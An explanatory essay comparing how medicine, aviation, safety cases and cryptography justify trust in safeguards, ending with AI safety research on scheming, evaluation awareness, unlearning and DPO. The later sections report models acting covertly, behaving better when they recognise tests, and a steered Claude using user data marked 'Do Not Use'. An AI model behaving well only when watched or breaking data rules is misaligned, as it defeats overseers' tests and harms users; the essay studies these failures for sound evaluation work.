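1. Identify the abnormality that causes the disease.
2. Show that the therapy acts on that cause, or on a biological process close to it.
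3. Describe the disease's natural history, meaning the course it takes in untreated patients.
4. Confirm that the therapy reached or edited its target.
5. For full approval, show that patients improved, or that a measurement established as a predictor of improvement did.

The company still needs results, but it may compare each patient's progress with what would have been expected without treatment, instead of with a separate group of patients. If a disease only ever gets worse, a clear recovery can be convincing even in a very small study. Once FDA has approved a gene-editing product, the company may be able to add versions for mutations that no patient in the trial had, if the evidence for the mechanism is strong enough.

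The reasons for relying on a mechanism are stronger here than they were for the arrhythmia drugs, which relied on a correlation between extra heartbeats and sudden death. In K.J.'s disease, a faulty gene leaves the body short of one enzyme, so ammonia builds up. Researchers understand each step, and doctors can measure the ammonia. Even so, a gene-editing therapy could repair the right gene and do harm elsewhere in the body, and confirming the edit would not reveal that harm.

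The first reactions were mostly welcoming, though BioCentury's *Makary’s plausible mechanism pathway praised as positive step, criticized for vagueness* (2025) reported complaints that the proposal was vague. Patient groups have since objected to the requirement for a well-characterised natural history. Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework May Exclude Patients It Aims To Help* reports that this requirement could rule out many rare diseases. But FDA has good reason to require it, because the agency must be able to tell improvement due to the therapy from a natural change in the disease, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) explains.

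FDA received 154 comments on the draft. Eglovitch (2026), in *Pharma industry wants clarity on plausible mechanism framework*, reports that industry groups asked for worked examples. The National Organization for Rare Disorders doubted that FDA would accept natural history studies, because it had seen FDA reject them before. The drug makers' association suggested extending the framework to some chronic diseases where "the scientific rationale and prior knowledge are strong", the risk is low and patients need better treatments. This extension would be harder to defend, because many cardiologists in 1986 would have called the rationale for suppressing extra heartbeats strong, and chronic diseases usually have enough patients for a proper trial.

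### London's case for unexplained AI

In a 2019 article, *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the Carnegie Mellon philosopher Alex John London argued against the common view that doctors should rely on an AI system's diagnosis only if someone can explain how the system reached it. He pointed out that doctors already rely on treatments they can't explain, including lithium and, for most of its history, aspirin. Medical theories about mechanisms have often been incomplete or wrong, and have sometimes led doctors to harm patients. Insisting on an AI system that people can explain may also lead to deaths if that system is less accurate. London would instead have developers show through careful testing that a system is accurate at a specific task, and restrict its use to that task.

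Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that models simple enough for people to follow are often as accurate as opaque ones, particularly on data such as age, test results and medical history. Where she is right, a hospital loses no accuracy by choosing the simpler model. Her case is harder to make for images, although she and her colleagues have built some interpretable models for those too.

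Another reply is that an accurate model may rely on something that does not hold elsewhere. John Zech and colleagues showed in 2018 that a neural network trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays often did worse on images from other hospitals. A network could identify an X-ray's hospital almost perfectly, and pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at the others, so knowing the hospital helped it predict pneumonia. London could answer that each hospital should test the system on its own patients, which would reveal the drop in accuracy but not the reason for it.

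A case from the 1990s fits London's view less well. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One model, made of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, but only because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. The most accurate model was a neural network, but it had probably learned the same pattern, and the researchers decided not to use it on patients. London's requirement would cover this problem if the hospital tested the decision to send people home and not just the predictions. However, the readable rules exposed the danger before any asthmatic patient had to take part in such a test.

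Medicine supports London's argument most strongly where tests of an AI system resemble drug trials. The FDA wants a trial to enrol the kind of people who will take the drug. A hospital can do much the same with a system that reads scans, by testing it on a random sample of its own recent scans and repeating the test when it buys a new scanner. The developer of a public chatbot cannot sample next year's users, some of whom will try to defeat its safeguards.

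Patients' hopes can affect how they feel or how hard they try on a walking test, even if they aren't trying to get the drug approved, so researchers conceal who is taking the placebo. The FDA may refuse to count a trial in which many patients could guess their treatment and the guess could have influenced the result. A model that recognises a test is like a patient who guesses their treatment, except that the model might change the behaviour the testers want to measure. Tumours and heart rhythms can't do this. Bacteria come a little closer because they can evolve resistance after an antibiotic goes on sale, but they don't hide resistance while researchers are testing the drug.

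## What engineering asks for before a design is relied on

A drug company can learn most of what it needs from a trial on a few thousand patients, but no flight test could last long enough to show that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours. An aircraft maker therefore has to argue from the design, working out which parts can fail, what each failure would do to the aircraft, and why several parts are very unlikely to fail together.

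### One in a billion

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs in the United States. Under the method in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a manufacturer lists everything a system does and asks what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. Failures with worse effects must be rarer.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable chance per flight hour |
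|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure comes from rough estimates that British officials made for Concorde in the 1960s. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems. They also assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and gave each an equal share of the risk:

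$$10^{-6} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed under these rules have been acceptably safe in service. That safety record is therefore part of the reason to trust the method of arguing from the design.

A low calculated probability of catastrophe isn't enough to satisfy the FAA. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks that failure is. The only exceptions are narrow, such as a failure that any experienced engineer would agree won't happen. A calculated probability of one in a billion also counts for little if experience shows that the failure occurs. Engineers therefore work down from each catastrophe to every combination of failed parts that could cause it, and up from each part to the effects of its failure.

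Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that aerospace systems are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because planes don't crash in tests. They think work on safety cases for frontier AI relies too heavily on tests just before release.

An argument from the design can fail if it misjudges the effects of a malfunction. The Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software could push the nose down based on a single sensor's signal. Boeing did not class a false activation as catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. In 2018 and 2019, two crews failed to regain control, and 346 people died. Congress then told the FAA to have manufacturers document such failures and the time pilots need to respond, and the 2024 guidance carries out that instruction.

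### Two channels and a shared cause

Suppose two computers can each move an aircraft's elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower its nose, and losing both would be catastrophic. Each computer fails about once in 100,000 hours, and the crew checks both before every one-hour flight. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both on the same flight is

$$10^{-5} \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-10}$$

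This is ten times better than the limit. By the 3/n rule, engineers could confirm the rate for one computer with 300,000 hours of testing, which would take 35 computers about a year. They could never test the pair long enough to confirm the combined rate. They can claim that rate only if the computers fail independently, which testing one computer at a time can't show.

Now suppose that one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both computers, such as a fire between them. If p is each computer's failure rate and β is the share of failures with a shared cause, the chance of losing both is about

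$$p^2 + \beta p = 10^{-10} + 0.01 \times 10^{-5} \approx 10^{-7}$$

This failure rate is a thousand times worse than before and a hundred times over the limit. A third computer would hardly help if the same fire reached it too. To stay within the limit, fewer than about one in 10,000 failures can have a shared cause. That share is too small to measure directly, so engineers go through the possible causes and try to rule each one out. The FAA's examples include leaking fluids, a lost power supply, a sensor that feeds several systems, and mistakes in design or maintenance. The agency counts a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

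An unnoticed failure also makes the calculation wrong. If mechanics test the backup computer only every 1,000 hours, and nobody would notice a failure between tests, the chance that it has already failed when the main computer fails averages about 0.5%. The chance of losing both rises to 5 in 100 million per hour, which is fifty times the limit. The maintenance schedule is therefore part of the argument that the design is safe.

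In 1989 a fan disc broke apart in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10. The fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the aircraft's control surfaces. The crew had no procedure for losing all three, because the designers had thought it practically impossible. They steered with the remaining engines and reached a runway at Sioux City, Iowa, but more than 110 of the 296 people on board died.

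Engineers find it harder to keep two programs from containing related mistakes than to keep two pipes apart. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers each wrote a program to the same specification without consulting one another. In a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independent programs would have, partly because different people found the same parts of the problem difficult. A company that added a second monitor to its chatbot would have the same difficulty. Two monitors that each miss one harmful answer in a hundred might together miss only one in 10,000, but if both learned from the same examples and miss the same wordings, they could still miss one in a hundred.

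### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

An analysis of this kind also fails if it leaves out a mechanism that nobody thought relevant. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, was a leading authority on suspension bridges. He had helped develop a theory of how the weight of a long bridge's cables and deck helps to steady it, which let engineers make the deck lighter and shallower. Engineers had used the theory to build several large bridges successfully, but the Tacoma bridge was much more slender.

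| Bridge | Opened | Main span ÷ depth of deck | Main span ÷ width of deck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate | 1937 | 168 | 47 |
| Bronx-Whitestone | 1939 | 209 | 31 |
| Tacoma Narrows | 1940 | 350 | 72 |

Moisseiff's theory covered traffic and the steady pressure of the wind, but not how a moving deck changes the flow of air around it. When a light, shallow deck with solid sides twists slightly, the wind can push it further in the direction it is already turning, so it takes more energy from the wind with each swing. Earlier decks had been heavy, stiff or wide enough to keep this effect small, so their success was poor evidence about a deck in which it would dominate. Moisseiff had allowed for the steady pressure of winds much stronger than 65 kilometres an hour, but on 7 November, in a wind of about that speed, the Tacoma deck began to twist violently and broke up about an hour later.

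There were warnings before the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed. Wind had wrecked several light suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, and the Tacoma deck had rippled up and down since before it opened.

The collapse is a reason to distrust a run of good results, and also a good theory applied outside the conditions it covers. Engineers found the remedy largely by testing model decks in wind tunnels, and the replacement bridge, which opened in 1950, had a much deeper deck with open sides. Fifty years after the collapse, researchers were still correcting one another about the exact cause of the twisting, and bridge builders had meanwhile relied on wind tunnel tests.

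### Safety cases

The FAA gives aircraft makers a fairly detailed method. In some other dangerous industries, the company that runs the plant has to make its own safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

*Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) traces the safety case to Britain's nuclear industry. A 1965 law required every nuclear plant to have a licence, and a standard licence condition required an adequate safety case. An explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and a disaster at Seveso in Italy followed two years later. From 1984, British regulations required chemical manufacturers to report their hazards and how they controlled them. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 men in 1988. Regulators wanted the operator to write the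 case because an operator knows its plant better than any inspector does.

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. The UK government's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, works through the claim that all aircrew are competent. The argument is that they are qualified, keep in practice and are regularly assessed, and the evidence includes logbooks and training records. Writing this out exposes a small mistake in the argument, because training units have to fly with learners who are not yet qualified. The manual therefore suggests claiming that everyone is either qualified or under instruction from a qualified instructor.

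The evidence can be a test or a long record instead of a mechanism, provided that the author explains why it supports the claim. Wilkinson thinks that operators benefit mainly from the work of preparing a safety case. While preparing one for a 1970s oil platform, a company realised that long stretches of the platform's pressure relief pipes had no emergency shutdown valves, and it spent about £6 million on changes.

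A safety case can also be useless. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, the Nimrod's safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, yet it missed the main dangers. The people preparing it widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

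According to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), the Nimrod's original manufacturers wrote its safety case without involving anyone at the base that flew and maintained the fleet. The customer signed it off during a slide presentation, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly dealt with. Haddon-Cave calls the result "paper safety". He says that military safety cases tended to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe, so they became self-fulfilling. Recognising that fuel and a pipe at 400 degrees were a dangerous combination required no new science, but the manufacturers had started from the conclusion that the aircraft was safe and so had little reason to look for dangers.

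Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", keep them short, and have the people who fly and repair the aircraft help write them. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Haddon-Cave still regards safety cases as invaluable when people use them properly. There is less formal evidence for their value than one might expect. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* asks researchers to work out how writing a safety case is supposed to make a system safer, and then to test whether it does.

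### Proof and public attack

Cryptographers, who design codes and other ways of protecting information, have to assume that intelligent opponents will search for a weakness. A designer's own failure to find one is very weak evidence that a code is secure, because anyone can invent a code that they can't break themselves. Cryptographers expect a new scheme to come with a proof from stated assumptions or to survive years of public attack, and preferably both.

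In 1979 Michael Rabin published an encryption scheme whose public key is the product of two large prime numbers. He proved that anyone with a method of reading the messages could use it to find the two primes. Mathematicians know of no fast way to find them on an ordinary computer, so a fast way to read the messages would be a major discovery. Unlike a list of failed attacks, Rabin's proof applies to attacks nobody has thought of yet.

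Rabin's proof still assumes that finding the primes is hard. Nobody has proved this, and a large enough quantum computer could find them. The proof also assumes that the attacker has only the public key. An attacker who can trick the owner into decrypting a few chosen messages can use the method in the proof to find the primes. A published proof can also be wrong. In 2004 Phillip Rogaway published OCB2, a method of encrypting messages and detecting changes to them, with a security proof, and it later became an international standard. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found a mistake in the proof that let them forge messages.

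AES, the cipher that protects much of the internet's traffic, has no proof like Rabin's. The US standards agency NIST chose it in 2000 from 15 candidates, after a public contest in which cryptographers attacked one another's designs. But its designers, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, did explain why some kinds of attack should fail. One kind follows how a difference between two messages spreads through the cipher. A difference passes through one of AES's substitution tables in any particular way with a probability of at most $2^{-6}$. Any path through four of the cipher's ten or more rounds involves at least 25 such tables, so treating the steps as independent gives a probability of at most

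$$\left(2^{-6}\right)^{25} = 2^{-150}$$

An attacker has only $2^{128}$ different message blocks to try, so following such a path has no realistic chance of working. This explanation covers one family of attacks. Confidence about the others rests mostly on the fact that many capable people have tried and failed to find one that works.

Such confidence can disappear quickly. SIKE, a scheme meant to resist quantum computers, used an idea cryptographers had been studying since 2011. It reached the fourth round of another NIST contest in July 2022. A few weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. Many developers now combine a new scheme with an older one, so an attacker has to break both.

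### Steam engines and "proven in use"

Engineers have also built useful machines long before anyone could fully explain them. Thomas Newcomen had a steam engine pumping water out of a mine by 1712. In the 1770s John Smeaton roughly doubled its efficiency by changing one feature at a time and measuring the result. Sadi Carnot did not publish his theory of how much work an engine can get from heat until 1824, and physicists formulated the laws of thermodynamics around 1850.

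However, Newcomen did know the steps by which his engine worked. Steam filled a cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed it, and outside air pressure pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. In the 1760s, James Watt used this kind of account to realise that the engine wasted most of its steam reheating the cylinder after each spray. He condensed the steam in a separate vessel, and his engines did about twice as much work per tonne of coal as Smeaton's.

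Engineers succeeded without the deepest explanation of how their designs worked, but they had a simpler one. Learning from experience was also deadly. Boiler explosions killed thousands of people throughout the nineteenth century, and boiler makers learned a good deal about safe design from those accidents.

Modern engineers can still rely on a good record if they meet certain conditions. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, calls such equipment "proven in use", and FAA has similar requirements for what it calls service history. In outline, the manufacturer should show that:

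1. The equipment is the same, including its software, or that any differences don't matter.
2. It will do the same job in conditions close to those in which it built up its record.
3. The record is long enough to support the failure rate claimed.
4. Users would have noticed and reported failures.
5. A failure would have no worse effect in the new use than in the old one.

A good service record counts for less as the possible harm grows. For a major failure, the FAA usually accepts good service history on similar equipment, together with a review of the design and its installation. For a catastrophic failure, service history can replace a detailed safety analysis only if the system is very simple and conventional, or if the manufacturer rigorously shows that it matches an older system in every relevant respect. To know which respects are relevant, an engineer needs some idea of how the system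 works. The Royal Navy didn't know how lemons prevented scurvy when it replaced them with limes, which were less effective.

Software that has worked well can fail when the conditions of use change, as happened on the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 in June 1996. Its guidance computers used software that had worked well on Ariane 4, but the new rocket built up sideways speed much faster. About 37 seconds into the flight, a number became too large for the space the program allowed for it. The backup computer, running the same software, had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket swerved and broke apart. The Nimrod's 30 years of flying were similarly weak evidence of its safety, because the fleet had aged, mechanics had modified it, and crews had begun to fly it more heavily.

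### Machine-learned components

A neural network is difficult to fit into this kind of analysis. Engineers can trace what happens when a valve sticks, but a network can give a wrong answer even when every part of it is working as designed. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on AI in aviation, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) explains that the rules cover systems that assist people or work jointly with them. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

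According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA wants AI to be explainable, among other things, but it also intends to limit how critical AI's tasks can be at first and to exclude systems that keep learning in service. If a system stops learning before approval, the version in the aircraft is the one engineers tested.

The proposal builds on EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which asks developers to define the conditions in which a component will operate and to show that their data represent those conditions. The guidance distinguishes the explanations engineers and accident investigators need from those a pilot needs during a flight. It also accepts that developers may not be able to explain a network's workings well enough, in which case they should reduce the remaining risk in other ways, such as by monitoring the network's output and switching to a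 conventional backup when something looks wrong.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a University of York method for building a safety case for a learned component. Developers start with the hazards of the whole system. A self-driving car, for example, may need a component that can locate pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away. Developers write that requirement before considering what kind of model to use, and they can make it less demanding if a conventional component provides a backup. They then turn it into requirements for the model, justify the training data, train and test the model, and check that it still works once it is part of the car. At each stage they write down an argument and its assumptions.

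Most of this is a design-level account of the system and outcome evidence about the network. A model-level account can help. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Sufficiency of training data* suggests using explanations to find out what a model has learned, so that developers can improve its training data. But the central argument in AMLAS is about whether the component meets its safety requirements in a defined environment, and developers can support much of that argument with tests.

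That environment can be hard to define even for a narrow task. Hawkins and colleagues mention models that predict which Covid-19 patients in intensive care will die. The predictions are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission rules, which depend on how many beds are free. The designers of a pedestrian detector can at least describe the roads, weather and lighting in which it will operate, but the developer of a general chatbot would struggle to describe its environment as well.

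## Checking whether a safeguard works in the way its authors say

If developers can't list all the conditions a chatbot will meet, they have to use their explanation of why its safeguard works to predict its behaviour in some of those conditions. That explanation can be wrong even when the test results are excellent.

In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a retired Berlin schoolteacher, exhibited a horse called Hans that answered sums by tapping a hoof. Von Osten believed he had taught Hans arithmetic, and a commission that investigated in 1904 found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst suspected that Hans was watching the questioner, who tensed while counting the taps and relaxed at the right number. Either explanation would account for Hans's success in front of a crowd. But if Hans could do arithmetic, he should also have been right when the questioner didn't know the answer, and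 Pfungst found that Hans nearly always got those sums wrong.

The same procedure works for a safeguard:

1. Write down the causal route that its authors claim.
2. Write down a rival route that would have produced the same results so far.
3. Find a situation in which the two routes predict different results.
4. Test the safeguard in that situation.

Hans's earlier answers were still correct after Pfungst's discovery. But von Osten could now expect a correct answer only when someone Hans could see already knew it, so he could not use the horse for calculations that nobody had done yet.

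People can always invent more explanations for a safeguard's results, so testers have to choose which to test. The rival explanations most worth testing predict that the safeguard will fail in a situation where people plan to rely on it. The claimed mechanism and a rival may also both contribute to the result, in which case a good test measures how much each contributes.

### Better values, or recognising a test

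An AI model is scheming if it secretly pursues aims that the people in charge of it don't share. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI and elsewhere tried to reduce scheming by training models to reason about written rules against deception before acting. They counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of these actions in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%.

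The models were supposed to improve by learning the rules and following them. But they might instead have become better at noticing when someone was testing their honesty, and behaved well then. Their written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. When Schoen and colleagues varied whether the models believed they were being tested, covert actions became rarer with that belief and more common without it. They concluded that recognizing the tests might explain part of the improvement.

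A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Let a be the share of tests that the model recognises. The rate that testers measure is then

$$r_{\text{test}} = a\,r_{\text{aware}} + (1-a)\,r_{\text{unaware}}$$

Suppose the trained model recognised 90% of the tests and never acted covertly in those. The measured 0.4% would then come entirely from the other 10%, where its rate of covert action would be 4%. If it hardly ever suspected a test in real use, its rate there should also be about 4%. That is ten times the measured rate but less than a third of the original 13%, so the training would have helped even if recognising tests explained much of the result.

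A model's written reasoning reveals awareness of being tested only if the model puts that awareness into words. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the low deception rates of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's researchers looked for that awareness inside the model by studying features, which are patterns in its activations that correspond to particular concepts. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features for ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training. These features also responded to emails that Anthropic had written to tempt the model into blackmail.

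Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that researchers weakened some of the model's internal features, including one for "fake or suspicious content", and put the model through simulated situations. In one, Claude was trying to build the best system for moderating online content and had access to real users' data marked "Do Not Use". It normally refused to touch the data, but with the "fake or suspicious content" feature weakened, it used the data and wrote that it was violating the company's policy. Across many simulations, weakening the features made the model mention tests less and generally behave somewhat worse.

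However, Claude never behaved worse in these experiments than the earlier models Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, and it usually behaved better. If recognising tests fully explained its improvement, weakening that recognition should have removed most of its advantage. The results are good evidence that something else had improved too, but they are not proof, because the researchers may have weakened only part of the model's awareness.

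This kind of intervention shows what a feature can do, which may be more than it does without intervention. Anthropic therefore also examined 1,000 ordinary responses from an earlier version of the model, ten to each of 100 tempting prompts. The strength of the features predicted whether a response would be good or bad only slightly better than chance, so evaluation awareness evidently explained a small part of the difference between responses.

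Nobody knows exactly how awareness of being tested improves behaviour. Anthropic pointed out that the model need not be deceiving anyone, because noticing a test might simply remind it of its ethical principles. The explanation matters for predicting how the model will behave in real use. If it only needs a reminder, including one in its instructions might be enough to make it behave well, but that might not work if it was trying to fool its testers.

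Results from 2026 leave the question open. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that weakening that model's evaluation awareness modestly increased some bad behaviour, particularly helping with misuse. One reading is that the model would help with more misuse in real life than in tests. Another is that asking "is this a test?" is part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would keep recognising misuse with real users. Mowshowitz says it shouldn't be very hard to test which is right. One way would be to give the model harmful requests copied from real conversations and see whether it refuses them as often as invented ones. In Claude Opus 4.7, the same kind of intervention reportedly increased deception more than it had in earlier models.

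In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models. The model's activations seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use, although Anthropic had so far found only modest effects on its behaviour. In July the company announced that Claude Opus 5 had scored better than its other recent models on an automated behaviour audit run by Anthropic. A model that had only become better at recognising audits would also score higher. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

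More realistic tests, such as OpenAI's replays of real conversations, would avoid much of this difficulty. Replays are less useful for scheming, which may appear only in rare or new situations.

### Removing knowledge or hiding it

Some developers want a model to lack dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. One method is unlearning, in which they train a finished model to forget a subject. The model then scores badly on questions about that subject. The claimed explanation is that the training removed the knowledge from the weights, but the knowledge may still be there and the model may only have stopped using it.

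Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of removal. Their example is the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. If a method has truly removed this fact, the weights should be no different, except by chance, from what they would have been if the right answer were 1949. In symbols,

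$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

Here Y is the right answer, θ is the weights before unlearning, and U(θ) is the weights afterwards. I is mutual information, which measures how much someone could learn about one thing by examining another.

An unlearning method may remove a fact from a model or only hide it. If the fact is only hidden, the right further training should bring it back, whereas a removed fact can return only if someone teaches it again. Deeb and Roger tested this with facts that are almost impossible to work out from one another, and made sure the further training did not teach the model the answers being tested. They tried several unlearning methods, each adjusted to do little damage to the model's other abilities. In every case, the model regained at least 88% of its original accuracy on facts from its main training, so most of that knowledge had only been hidden. For a model that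 had originally answered 80% of four-choice questions correctly, regaining 88% of that accuracy would mean answering about 70% correctly, compared with 25% from guessing.

Deeb and Roger also found signs that unlearning looks more thorough when testers use facts they have recently taught the model instead of facts from its main training. A developer could therefore use a reasonable-looking test and still overestimate how thorough the unlearning was. *K-Bench* (2026) compares thirteen methods and warns of a similar problem. Methods that intervene while the model is answering, instead of changing its weights, may suppress what the model says without changing what it represents internally.

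An alternative is never to teach the model the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after removing documents that might contain knowledge related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two words from a blocklist, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A less strict version used a small AI model to recheck some of these documents. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training, and the researchers saw no damage to unrelated abilities.

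O'Brien and colleagues compared these models with ones trained on all the data and then put through circuit breaking, a later stage of training that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text. They first had to fix the test, because someone who always picked the longest answer would score 46% on the standard set of four-choice questions about the subject. They removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also ran a version in which the model judged each answer separately.

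| Situation | Model trained on filtered data | Model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions on the subject | Scores poorly | Scores poorly |
| Questions after further training | Still scores poorly in most tests, after up to 10,000 steps | Regains the knowledge far sooner |
| Questions with a text containing the answer | Often answers correctly | Often fails to answer correctly |

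The second row, unlike the first, could show which safeguard had left the model ignorant. Circuit breaking wore off even when the further training was unrelated to biology, so a company could accidentally remove the safeguard by training the model on its own documents.

Circuit breaking does better in the third row. A model that has never learned a subject can still read about it, so filtering may offer little protection when the model can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues got their best overall results by combining the two methods, although no combination withstood every attack they tried.

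A developer can explain why filtering works without knowing what any weight does, because a model can't memorize a document it wasn't trained on. O'Brien and colleagues used a similar argument to predict that teaching a model false facts about dangerous biology would protect it better than filtering alone, and a small earlier experiment had supported this. But the false documents brought no convincing benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores on tests of the subject. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

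Whether unlearning can hide knowledge instead of removing it and still be good enough depends on who can alter the model. If a company publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model and might recover the knowledge, so it matters a great deal that the knowledge is still there. If the company keeps the weights on its own computers, users can't retrain the model, and unlearning may be a useful safeguard against ordinary questions. Telling a regulator that the model doesn't have the knowledge would still be misleading.

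### How training reduces toxic language

Researchers have come closest to watching a safeguard's mechanism in studies of toxic language, such as insults and obscenities. Many developers reduce it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which they show a model pairs of possible continuations of a text, one preferred and one rejected. Training adjusts the model to reduce

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_0(y_+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_0(y_-)}\right)$$

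averaged over all the pairs. Here π is the probability that the model now gives to a continuation, π₀ is the probability it gave before training, $y_+$ is the preferred continuation and $y_-$ the rejected one. The constant β sets how strongly to weigh the comparison, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Training therefore favours the polite continuation over the toxic one. Since the formula contains only the probabilities of outputs, many different changes inside the model would satisfy it.

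*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examined how direct preference optimization (DPO) changed GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. Much of the model is made up of neurons that each add a fixed list of numbers, or vector, to its running calculation, scaled by how active the neuron is. The researchers identified 128 vectors that pushed the model towards toxic words. DPO cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. It left these vectors almost unchanged, but their neurons became less active. The researchers concluded that training had taught the model to bypass its ability to produce toxic text without removing that ability. When they made the vectors active again, the toxic language returned.

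That experiment showed that the toxic neurons could still do harm. It didn't show how much of the improvement came from quietening them. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured this in four models, and Lee was one of the authors. They took each model as it was before DPO, set only its 256 most toxic neurons to their average activity after DPO, and measured the toxicity again. In GPT-2 Medium the score fell from 0.545 to 0.465, while full DPO brought it down to 0.210. The share of the improvement that came from these neurons was therefore

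$$\frac{0.545-0.465}{0.545-0.210} \approx 24\%$$

In the other models it was even smaller.

| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Share from the 256 most toxic neurons | Share from the four larger groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% | 121% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% | 117% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% | 94% |

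The last column comes from their replacement account. DPO slightly changes the activity of neurons throughout the model. Just over half of these changes point away from toxicity, and the rest point towards it. Yang and colleagues divided the neurons whose changes point away from toxicity into four groups, according to whether each neuron's vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether its activity was positive or negative before training. Applying the changes in all four groups roughly reproduced the effect of DPO. In two models the effect was larger than DPO's, presumably because the neurons whose changes pointed towards toxicity were left out.

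This result is a little less impressive than the percentages suggest, because the researchers had chosen neurons that changed in a helpful direction. But they also used the account to design a new method, which adjusts neurons' activity directly, without training the model or looking at what DPO had done to it. With suitable settings, this method reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, though the models' text then matched reference sentences somewhat less well. This shows that the account is good enough to build on, but it doesn't prove that DPO works in exactly this way, since more than one method can reduce toxicity.

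The correction changed what a developer could sensibly do next, though not how much toxicity DPO removed. Someone who trusted the first account might have monitored a few hundred neurons for signs of failure, and would have missed most of what the safeguard did. The correction did not overturn the claim that the model keeps a hidden ability to produce toxic language, so developers still have reason to expect that the right prompt or further training could bring that language back.

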